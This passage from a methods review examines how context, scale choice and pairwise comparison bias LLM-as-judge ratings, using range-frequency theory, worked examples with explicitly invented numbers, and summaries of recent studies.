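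Under the frequency principle, raters tend to use all categories equally often. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) explicitly asked GPT-5-mini to do this when rating the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. On the five-point scale, 1 meant the worst fifth of that group and 5 the best fifth. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% of the executives when it rated them one at a time, and to 0.8% when it rated them in groups of five.

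If each group of five had been the whole context set, the basic formula would have given its weakest member a 1, so 20% of the scores would have been 1s. But the instructions told GPT-5-mini to compare each executive with all the others in the S&P 500, and the model also knows something about most of these people. The result does show that neither including other executives in the prompt nor specifying a target distribution is enough to make a judge use the whole scale.

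Job applications produced a very different result. GPT-5-mini wrote applications at five levels of quality, and a separate instance then rated them on a similar scale. When it rated them in groups of five, it gave each rating to about 20% of the applications. The frequency principle would produce this distribution, but so would accurate judging, because the quality levels were about equally common. Ratings made in groups of five were closer to the intended quality than ratings of single applications, so seeing the other applications seems to have helped with calibration.

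Rilke and Sliwka compared groups of different sizes, not different quality. But because they formed the groups at random and knew each application's intended quality, their data could also show whether an application gets a lower rating when the others in its group are stronger.

In a third task, GPT-5-mini rated workers who had transcribed words from images. It saw only one worker at a time, but the prompt included the average and standard deviation of all workers' results. The model gave each of the five ratings to between 16% and 22% of the workers. A judge can therefore spread its ratings across the scale without seeing other items, if the prompt describes how the items' results are distributed.

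### Judges that stick to their own standards

A judge's prior knowledge can outweigh the instructions in its prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) had 13 judges classify requests as safe or unsafe under different safety policies. One policy treated all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe, and another was stricter than usual throughout. These policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed only about 5%.

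When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" and left out any mention of safety, the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well, so the judges hadn't simply misunderstood the policies. They seem to apply a learned standard when they see the words "safe" and "unsafe". If rating scales work the same way, examples should shift scores more on a scale with bare numbers than on one with familiar labels such as "harmful".

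Background information also had a limited effect. When the prompt explained the regional terms and events in those requests, the judges kept over 70% of their verdicts. Keeping them is less of a failing here, because the explanations didn't change which verdict was correct, and many judges probably knew the terms already. Explanations of slang and events from after mid-2024 did improve accuracy.

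None of these tests put other items beside the target, so they don't measure contrast. The judges in the batching experiments changed 13–16% of their harm decisions when only the batch was different. Those experiments used other, mostly smaller models, but the comparison suggests that a judge could ignore a policy it should follow and still be influenced by neighbouring items that shouldn't affect its decision.

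### Which predictions have been tested?

Researchers have tested only the most general prediction of range-frequency theory on language models, which is contrast. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed it, while Llama 2 did so less consistently. The more specific predictions have at best indirect evidence:

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A wider range shifts the scores of targets that keep their rank | Relevance scores after excellent or irrelevant passages | Range, rank and average changed together |
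| Skew shifts middling targets even when the extremes stay the same | Temkit's mostly negative and mostly positive histories | Every earlier text came with a verdict |
| Skew has a smaller effect on finer scales | None | No study compared scales on the same items |
| More examples strengthen the effect of skew | Relevance scores with twice as many passages | Contrast grew in the GPT models and shrank in the Llama models |

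No published study seems to have fitted the theory to an LLM judge's scores or estimated its range weight. The estimate from the ratings of money is only a rough inference, and it concerns numbers rather than texts.

In the contrast and batching experiments, the judge scored the neighbours as well as the target. The results are therefore most relevant when a judge scores several answers together, as happens when some systems train a model. They are less relevant to prompts with a few unscored examples beside a single target, where the theory's predictions are clearest.

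## How can the shift be measured without mistaking it for something else?

To learn how a judge uses its examples, a researcher has to change the examples' range separately from the target's rank among them. Chen and colleagues changed both at once, but the three context sets from the worked example separate the two. The test proposed below is not an established method, and its ratings are invented.

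### Estimating λ and w

The basic formula of range-frequency theory assumes that a judge considers only the items in the prompt, but a real judge also has standards of its own. Let λ be the weight of the items in the prompt, from 0 (the judge ignores them) to 1 (it ignores everything else). Let J<sub>0</sub> be its judgment of the target alone. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

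J = (1 − λ)J<sub>0</sub> + λ[wR + (1 − w)F]

On a 1–10 scale, the rating is 1 + 9J. In each of the three sets, the judge rates a target of quality 50 beside five examples without scores.

- Between the mostly good set {10, **50**, 60, 70, 80, 90} and the mostly poor set {10, 20, 30, 40, **50**, 90}, F rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while R stays the same. The predicted rise in the rating is S = 5.4λ(1 − w).
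- Between the mostly poor set and the narrow set {10, 20, 30, 40, **50**, 60}, R rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while F stays the same. The predicted rise is G = 2.7λw.

Solving for the two unknowns gives

λ = (S + 2G) / 5.4

w = 2G / (S + 2G)

| Prompt | Average rating (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target alone | 6.00 |
| Mostly good set | 5.53 |
| Mostly poor set | 6.07 |
| Narrow set | 6.88 |

Here S is 0.54 and G is 0.81, so λ is 0.4 and w is 0.75. G is only one and a half times S, but the range value has three times the weight of the frequency value because R changed half as much as F.

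Any two rises produce some values of λ and w, so obtaining those values is not evidence for the theory. The rating of the target alone provides one check. That rating was 6.00, so with these estimates the formula predicts 0.6 × 6.00 + 0.4 × 6.175 = 6.07 for the mostly poor set, which matches the table. If the target alone had been rated 7, the formula would have predicted 6.67, and something else would have to be lowering the scores. The estimates of λ and w would still be correct if this other effect lowered scores equally in all three sets. This is useful because Temkit's judges became more lenient after any history of judgments.

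The researcher can also check the shift with the pair of sets that separates rank from average quality, {10, 40, 44, 46, **50**, 90} and {10, 20, **50**, 54, 56, 90}. The estimates predict that the target will score 0.36 points higher in the first set.

An estimate of w near 0 would be ambiguous. The formula averages two separate judgments, but a judge might instead pool the prompt's items with all the items it remembers, as in Birnbaum and Rouvere's supplementary model. If the remembered items already span the whole range, the test gives w = 0 even for a judge whose true range weight is 0.5. Repeating the test with an example outside the usual range, such as gibberish, could distinguish such a judge from one whose range weight really is near 0.

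The test also needs a judge that responds noticeably to its examples. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each average comes from 64 independent calls, giving a standard error of 0.1. The 95% intervals are then about 0.31 to 0.49 for λ and 0.61 to 0.89 for w. If λ were only 0.1, the interval for w would widen to about 0.2 to 1.

Finally, the judge has to detect the quality differences the researcher intended. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) checked this with answers already known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, judges rated the right answers 1.59 points above the wrong ones when they lacked the solution and 3.30 above when they had it.

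A judge that misses such differences gives misleading estimates. If the judge in the example perceived the answers of quality 80 and 90 as no better than a 70, G would shrink from 0.81 to 0.36. S would stay the same, because the mostly good and mostly poor sets would still share their extremes and the target would keep its rank in each. The researcher would then estimate λ at 0.23 and w at 0.57, making the judge seem more sensitive to rank than it is. A safer method is to have the judge rate every example alone, many times, and to calculate R from those averages.

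### Controls

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Show the same examples with and without scores | Mistaking the influence of the numbers for that of the texts |
| Pair both good and poor texts with both high and low scores | Missing two opposite effects that cancel out |
| Shuffle the examples | Effects of position, such as copying the most recent score |
| Match the length of the examples across sets | A reaction to longer texts rather than better ones |
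| Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | Mistaking ordinary sensitivity to wording for an effect of context |
| Run each prompt many times | Chance variation between runs |
| Use targets of middling quality | False effects at the ends of the scale |

Only the version without scores should be used to estimate λ and w, since a score also shows where its example falls on the scale. The versions with scores measure the influence of the numbers. Suppose a judge gives the same target these invented ratings:

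| Example in the prompt | Labeled 9 | Labeled 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good text | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Poor text | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The good text lowers the rating by 0.6 compared with the poor one, and the high label raises it by 1.0 compared with the low one. A researcher who tried only the natural pairings, good with 9 and poor with 3, would get ratings of 6.0 and 5.6, find weak assimilation and miss the contrast. Mismatched pairings are also risky, because Xie and Alanwar's judges tended to be less certain when the earlier verdicts didn't match the texts. Milder mismatches, such as a 7 on a text that deserves a 5, should cause less trouble.

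The order of the neighbours accounted for much of the variation in Xie and Alanwar's batches, so the researcher should shuffle them, using the same set of orders for every context set, and keep the target in the same place. Prompt length also needs attention because good answers are often longer than poor ones, which may make a prompt full of good examples longer.

Rerunning a prompt and rewording it measure different kinds of noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated runs of a fixed prompt measure only sampling randomness. In its pilot with 20 responses, the judge gave identical scores in two runs, but it might still have given different scores if the same instruction had been worded differently. If swapping good examples for poor ones shifts a score no more than replacing "rate" with "grade" does, the shift is hardly evidence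 of contrast.

Three wordings are too few to establish this baseline. If their effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate. With ten wordings, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

Too few runs per wording cause the opposite problem, making the wordings look more different than they are. Suppose a judge passes an answer half the time under each of two wordings. If the researcher makes two calls with each wording, the observed pass rates will differ in five cases out of eight. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate of instability between prompts is too high for this reason, and proposes a correction.

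The researcher also has to keep the model version fixed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that changing versions could produce a false decline of 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of a Brazilian exam. That is equivalent to 1.2 points on a 1–10 scale, more than twice the invented skew effect. A researcher who ran the good examples one month and the poor ones the next could mistake an update for contrast, so it is better to mix the conditions within a single session. As a rough guide to sample size, having both versions score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes in the audit, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

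### How the ends of the scale create false effects

Many judges give most answers scores near the top of the scale. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, 57.5% of 171,155 ratings were exactly 5 on a five-point scale. Adding poor examples to the prompt could raise at most 42.5% of those ratings, however much it improved the judge's impression of the dialogues. The problem varies by judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10, two GPT-OSS models spread their scores widely, while two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10.

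A ceiling on scores can hide part of a shift, and it can also make a uniform shift seem to depend on answer quality. Suppose poor examples raise a judge's impression of every answer by 1.5 points. On a scale that ends at 10, a middling answer's score rises from 6 to 7.5, but a strong answer's score can rise only from 9.5 to 10.

| Target (invented scores) | Good examples | Poor examples | Change |
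|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Strong | 9.5 | 10.0 | +0.5 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives the difference-in-differences, which here is 1.0. This suggests that the examples affect middling answers more than strong ones, although the judge's impressions shifted equally.

This false effect is easy to mistake for a real one because range-frequency theory also predicts a larger shift for middling answers than for the best ones. A researcher can separate the two explanations by making a middling answer the best item in its set. The target has R = F = 1 in both {10, 15, 20, 25, 30, **60**} and {10, 40, 45, 50, 55, **60**}, so the theory predicts no difference between them. An equal shift of all impressions would still show up, as long as the target's score stayed well below 10.

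A maximum score can hide part of the shift even when the average is below it. Suppose a judge scores out of 10 and, without that limit, would give an answer 7 on half the runs and 11 on the other half. The reported scores are 7 and 10, which average 8.5. If the context adds one point to what the judge would give without the limit, the reported scores become 8 and 10, and the average rises by only half a point. The researcher therefore needs to look at all the scores, not just the mean.

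In the experiment with bare scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores fell more when they had started near the ceiling. For each point of distance from the maximum, the drop was 0.21 points smaller (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41), so the ceiling may have added to the effect without causing all of it.

The bottom of the scale can cause similar problems. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how much chatbots reinforce users' one-sided emotional attachments, had two judges score the same conversations. In the control condition, one judge averaged 0.29 and the other 1.21, because the second rarely gave a 0. This higher baseline shrank or even reversed the effects measured with the second judge. The two judges disagreed about the direction of the effect in 7 of 24 comparisons, although they ranked the chatbots almost identically.

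Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, warn that ordinary differences-in-differences are problematic for outcomes with limits and recommend models designed for them, such as logit models. These measure changes in log-odds, so a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 73% is about as large as one from 88% to 95%. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020), written for survey research, expresses effects as changes in the probability of each category, or of reaching at least a given category. For a judge, that would mean reporting how often the target gets at least a 7, at least an 8 and so on.

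A result that depends on the unit of measurement is suspect, and *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) shows how to check for this. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the easy part of a benchmark, but only from 57% to 66% on real duplicates. The benchmark improvement was also larger in log-odds and as a share of errors removed. But the fraction of that improvement that failed to carry over to real data was about 80% in points and log-odds and 60% in errors removed, so the direction of the difference was more robust than its size.

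*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests a model that treats scores as ordered categories, not as evenly spaced numbers. The probability that a judge gives score k, counting from 0, is proportional to

exp[ Σ (θ − δ − α − τ<sub>m</sub>) ], with m running from 1 to k.

Here θ is the ability of the model that wrote the answer, δ is the difficulty of the question, and α is the severity of the judge. Each τ<sub>m</sub> is the threshold for reaching category m, so the step from 9 to 10 can be harder than the step from 5 to 6. A researcher could add a term for the context set. If a single constant for each set fits the scores as well as terms that vary with the target, the limits of the scale are enough to explain why strong and middling answers shifted by different amounts.

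Rounding can distort the estimates even in the middle of the scale. If the judge in the first example gave only whole numbers, and always the same one for a given prompt, the three sets would produce a 6, a 6 and a 7. S would be 0 and G would be 1, so the researcher would estimate w at 1 and conclude that rank had no influence. Using many middling targets of slightly different quality solves this, because a small shift then moves some of their scores to the next whole number.

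### How much does the scale alone move scores?

Four studies from 2026 kept the texts and criteria the same and changed only the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models rate the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments, 11,700 texts in all. The 16 scales differed in format (whole numbers or any number), range (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and sign (centred on zero or without negative numbers). They converted all scores to a 0–1 range and compared scales that differed in only one of these ways.

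| What changed | Average movement (share of the scale) | Texts in a different category (low, middle or high) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A tenth of a 1–10 scale is 0.9 points, which is more than either of the hypothetical context effects, so a researcher should not compare good examples on one scale with poor examples on another.

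Part of this movement comes from rounding. On a three-point scale of whole numbers, converted scores can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the unrounded scores were spread evenly, rounding would move them by 0.125 on average. Jo and colleagues found that scores on three-point scales moved by 0.146 between the two formats, so rounding could explain most of that movement. On 21-point scales, it would explain only about 0.013 of the 0.078 they found. Their measure also doesn't subtract the differences that would appear between two runs on the same scale, so some of the movement could be sampling noise.

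Toxicity was by far the most sensitive task, with 29–40% of texts changing category. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale. A mildly toxic comment that scores 2 on a scale from −5 to +5 then converts to 0.7, which counts as highly toxic. Adding a detailed rubric barely changed the sensitivity of any task.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) accounts for sampling noise. It reversed the numbers on a rubric while keeping the descriptions, converted the scores back, and compared their disagreement with the original scores to the disagreement between two runs of the same judge on the original scale. The repeated run agreed at least as well as the reversed scale in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of five benchmarks, so a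 larger model is not necessarily less affected.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on 13 scales, some of them deliberately odd, such as −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. Once converted to a 100-point scale, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a 0–5 scale. The share was larger for tasks that needed more judgment, such as rating writing, than for mathematics or code with checkable answers.

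A further test, on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, was the most revealing. GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 58.5% of the time, apparently because of a bias toward round numbers, and a 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100. As a result, 81.5% of the scores were more than 10 points away from those on a 0–100 scale. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 disrupted the scores far less, since the score the judge favored, 2.0, is close to the top. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped a great deal in mathematics but much less with open-ended questions.

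A judge's bias toward certain scores also affects the test of examples. If a judge is strongly biased toward 7 over 6 or 8, a weak context effect may leave its score unchanged, while a slightly stronger one may change it by a whole point.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on more ordinary scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The agreement between the average human and average model scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

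These differences are weak evidence of which scale makes models judge better. The students changed scales too, and agreement among the six men was lower on the 0–10 scale (0.836) than on the others (0.904 and 0.898), so the human ratings may explain part of the dip. The best scale also varied by task. On MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended questions, 0–10 gave the highest agreement, though that result comes from only 25 items.

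### Do more categories weaken context effects?

In Parducci and Wedell's experiments, skew affected people's ratings less on scales with more categories. None of the three studies that compared different ranges tested this in language model judges, because none put other examples beside the target. Jo and colleagues left examples out to avoid effects of selection and order. Li, Zhao and colleagues also allowed fractions on all three scales, so a rater could make equally fine distinctions on 0–5 and 0–100. Kim and colleagues found that scores were generally steadier on wider ranges, but this finding concerns the effect of changing the scale, not of neighbouring texts.

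To answer the question, a researcher would run the three context sets on several scales, allow only whole numbers, and estimate λ and w separately for each scale. As a share of the scale, the formula predicts a skew effect of 0.6λ(1 − w) and a range effect of 0.3λw. There are then two ways in which a finer scale could halve the skew effect:

| Judge | Skew effect | Range effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale: λ = 0.4, w = 0.5 | 12% of the scale | 6% |
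| Finer scale, if w rises to 0.75 | 6% | 9% |
| Finer scale, if λ falls to 0.2 | 6% | 3% |

In the middle row, the judge relies on its examples as much as before but gives less weight to rank, as people do according to range-frequency theory. In the bottom row, it relies less on the examples overall. An experiment that varied only the skew couldn't distinguish these two cases.

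## Does pairwise comparison avoid the problem?

A judge that only picks the better of two answers gives no number, so a full-marks ceiling or a liking for round numbers can't distort its verdict directly. Comparison may also cancel the effect of the examples themselves, provided that they change only how the judge turns its impressions into scores, as range-frequency theory assumes. Write f<sub>c</sub>(q) for the score that an answer of quality q gets in context c. Within any one context, a better answer gets a higher score, so

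f<sub>c</sub>(a) > f<sub>c</sub>(b) exactly when a > b.

A judge with both answers in one prompt should then pick the same winner whatever examples stand beside them.

### When the order survives

The argument requires both answers to share a context. Otherwise the worse one can come out ahead, as 450 did against 550 in Birnbaum's experiment. Two sets from the worked example show the same thing, again with w = 0.5:

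| Answer | In {10, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90} | In {10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60} |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 60 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| Quality 50 | 4.15 | 8.2 |

The better answer scores higher within each column, but the worse one can win 8.2 to 5.6 when the two scores come from different columns. This can happen whenever a system draws new examples for each answer. Including an old score for only one of the two answers in the prompt can skew a pairwise comparison in a similar way, because it can shift the judge's rating of that answer alone.

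For pairwise comparison to avoid the problem, context must also act on the judge's overall impression rather than on its separate parts. Suppose answer A scores 80 for accuracy and 40 for clarity, while B scores 70 and 55. With equal weights, B wins by 62.5 to 60. An extraordinarily clear example could double the range of the judge's clarity scale, which would halve both clarity scores. A would then win by 50 to 48.75, even though both answers were in the same prompt. Mellers and Birnbaum's raters seem to have combined two exam results before context affected their judgments, which would preserve the order, but a language model might not work that way.

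### From comparisons to scores

A list of winners is awkward to use, so most leaderboards convert it into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The model gives each competitor i a strength s<sub>i</sub> and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(s<sub>i</sub>) / [exp(s<sub>i</sub>) + exp(s<sub>j</sub>)].

The difference in strength is therefore the logarithm of the odds of winning. If model A beats model B on 75% of questions, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's strength is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher. If B beats C on 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the difference is about 0.41. The predicted odds for A against C are then 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or a win rate of 82%, even if A and C have never been compared. With more data, a program finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same differences on a scale where 400 points correspond to odds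 of 10 to 1.

Adding 5 to every model's strength changes none of these probabilities, so the scores measure how far apart the models are but not whether any of them is good.

### Do anchors that move estimates also move choices?

*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments. In one, 191 doctors judged whether a patient's chance of having a blood clot in the lung was above or below an anchor of either 1% or 90%, then estimated the chance and chose a treatment. Estimates averaged 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one, but the treatments were equally aggressive. In the other, 99 patients with HIV estimated the risk of infecting a partner after a condom broke. Their estimates averaged 43% after the low anchor and 64% after the high one, and again the anchor had no clear effect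 on the action they recommended.

People who gave higher estimates did choose more aggressive treatment. Brewer and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. In standardised units, the high anchor raised the doctors' estimates by 0.51, and each one-unit increase in the estimate raised the aggressiveness of treatment by 0.46, so the anchor raised aggressiveness by 0.23 through the estimates. But among doctors with the same estimate, those who had seen the high anchor chose treatment that was 0.24 less aggressive. Scale distortion would explain this, because a 50% risk feels small to someone who has just considered 90%. Another possibility is that anxious people estimate higher risks and want more treatment, and that the anchor never affected choices.

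The experiments suggest only that a number in a judge's prompt may affect its ratings more than its choices between answers. The doctors' treatments fell into just three levels, and most doctors chose the middle one, so a small effect would have been easy to miss. Brewer and colleagues also cite consumer studies in which anchors did affect choices. Choosing a treatment for one patient also differs from choosing the better of two answers.

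### Rating and comparing the same answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on language models. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for one of two models' answers. It rated each answer alone from 0 to 100 and also compared the two directly. Landesberg checked the ratings and the comparisons against reference scores supplied with the data.

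| | Rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct with ties broken at random | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row shows how much better the judge's picks were than random ones, with 100% meaning that it always chose the better answer. Rating did badly mainly because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. Its ratings tied in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favoured one answer. When it compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%, ranging from 66% for small differences in quality to 94% for large ones. The judge could evidently detect many differences that its ratings didn't show.

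About two thirds of the improvement comes from comparison producing fewer ties. If it had produced just as few ties but been right on only 75.2% of the other pairs, its accuracy with random tie-breaking would have been about 74%.

Pairwise comparison lost this advantage on a harder test, in which the judge had to find the best of four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 questions, comparing every pair captured 12.3% of the possible gain, against 26.2% with ratings. With GPT-5 on 40 questions, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. These samples are small. Comparison also used at least twice as many tokens. The main test was easier partly because 500 of its pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

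Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that pairwise comparison agreed with human reviewers no better than absolute scoring did. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference from 1 to 10, based on their abstracts. In a separate run, the model compared the papers in pairs, with about ten comparisons per paper, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for absolute scoring and 0.410 for pairwise comparison.

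With a pass mark of 6, direct rating rejected 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while comparison rejected 66.4%. Almost every paper passed under direct rating because 97% of the ratings were between 6 and 8. The Elo ratings from comparison were spread more widely, partly because Huang and Zhou had stretched them to run from exactly 1 to exactly 10, which they didn't do with the direct ratings.

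To separate how each method ranked the papers from where it placed their scores, they repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and gave each method its own pass mark, set to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Agreement with the reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for rating, while comparison reached 0.079. Both figures are poor, and setting such a pass mark requires knowing the true rejection rate. But moving the threshold was enough to remove the apparent advantage of comparison.

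Part of the remaining difference between formats is noise, which repetition reduces. When Huang and Zhou averaped five ratings of each of the 232 papers, using as many calls as the comparisons did, the rank correlation rose to 0.482. Comparisons can be very consistent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates the reliability that a single judge approaches as the number of test questions grows. This limit was 0.986 out of 1 for comparisons in both orders, 0.623 for a generic rating rubric, and 0.798 for a rating template written for the benchmark MT-Bench. High reliability means that the judge repeats its ranking of the models, which it could also do if it consistently favoured the wrong thing.

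In both matched tests, the judge rated each answer with no other answers in the prompt. Where pairwise comparison did better, the advantage therefore came from breaking ties or placing scores differently. Neither result shows that pairwise comparison resists the influence of examples. To test that, one would have to put good examples, then poor ones, beside the same pair of answers and check whether the winner changes.

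### The opponent is a context too

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees each answer in the context of the other and may attend to any difference between them, relevant or not. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four Llama and Qwen judges on MT-Bench. They had the answer that a judge ranked lower rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judge then changed its preference in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the preference came from separate ratings.

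The judges also saw pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. They rated the two answers equally in 85–93% of these pairs, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly, even though the prompt offered that option.

A judge that gave every answer the same score would look equally robust in this test. But Tripathi and colleagues also paired a fully correct answer with one that broke one, two or three instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive made pairwise comparison much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but left the accuracy of ratings almost unchanged. So the ratings reflected the broken instructions and were less affected by tone than the comparisons were.

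These results are more consistent with Landesberg's than they seem, because comparison makes a judge more sensitive to small differences of every kind. That sensitivity helps when the difference is in quality, as in many of Landesberg's tied pairs, and hurts when it is in tone.

Small differences between answers also make verdicts unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair, and for 28% of the pairs, more than 20% did. When the same judges rated the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

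Yagubyan concludes that comparison can make a negligible difference look decisive. The small gaps are weak evidence for this, because the answers' average scores, 9.3 and 9.4, left little room for a difference. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the instability is position bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that, without balancing the order, this bias was 1.23 times the median effect an evaluation is trying to detect. Running each comparison in both orders is therefore a minimum requirement. Yagubyan's pairs needed an average of 11 runs before a majority vote had a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

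Replacing one answer can reverse a judge's ranking of two others. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the other two kept their order. The order reversed in 7–11% of cases when the replaced answer came last in the prompt and in 14–17% when it came first. The larger effect of an early answer is expected in a model that processes text from left to right.

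Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a third answer should not change the odds between the other two. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this with four judges and models from Chatbot Arena. When the added answer came from a model closely related to one of the other two, it took votes mainly from that model. Much of this could happen even if context had no effect on the judges, because related models tend to do well on the same questions and so compete for the same wins. The effect was weaker within individual questions, but two of the judges still showed it.

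### Preferences that go in circles

With numerical scores, if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. Comparisons can break this rule. Imagine a judge that prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. No set of scores can represent all three verdicts.

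*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models with one fixed opponent. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models violated the rule on 4–8% of questions, most often when the models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21–23%, close to the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin for each comparison. Position bias caused many of the violations, but GPT-4-Turbo had some even on questions where reversing the order of the answers changed none of its preferences. Reasoning step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of violations.

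When Xu and colleagues averaged over all questions and both orders, no cycles remained among the 20 models, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level, so they should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%. Such small discrepancies can change a ranking when models are close. Using each of the 20 models in turn as the opponent gave 20 rankings, and only four models had the same place in all of them.

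Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths makes the results depend less on one opponent. This raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964, but for 20 models it takes 190 pairings instead of the 19 needed with a single shared opponent. Xu and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with fewer pairings by using a tournament that matches each new model against opponents close to its level.

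### Why the best model makes a poor opponent

Many benchmarks still use a single baseline opponent, or anchor, to save money, and developers often choose a very strong model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as anchors in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Five judges compared the models' answers to the 750 questions in the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark. For each anchor, the researchers checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all possible pairings.

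Models in the middle of the ranking made the best opponents, and the strongest and weakest models made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.957 when the opponent was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. Measured against human votes, changing the opponent made a difference of 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge made a difference of 0.18 when all pairings were compared.

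An opponent that nearly always wins gives nearly everyone the same result. In about 500 of the 750 questions, o3 beat all the other models, so those verdicts said nothing about which of the losers was better. The Bradley–Terry model shows how much this costs. Take two models that win 50% and 60% of comparisons with a middling opponent, then replace it with one whose odds against each are 19 times better. If wins on a question are independent, the results are:

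| Opponent | Model X wins | Model Y wins | Questions of 750 where only one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 375 |
| Very strong | 5% | 7.3% | 87 |

X and Y differ in strength by the same amount in both rows, but a developer would need about four times as many questions to detect the difference with the stronger opponent. A very weak opponent causes the same problem because it nearly always loses. This would happen even with no context effect and a perfectly consistent judge, and cycles would make it worse.

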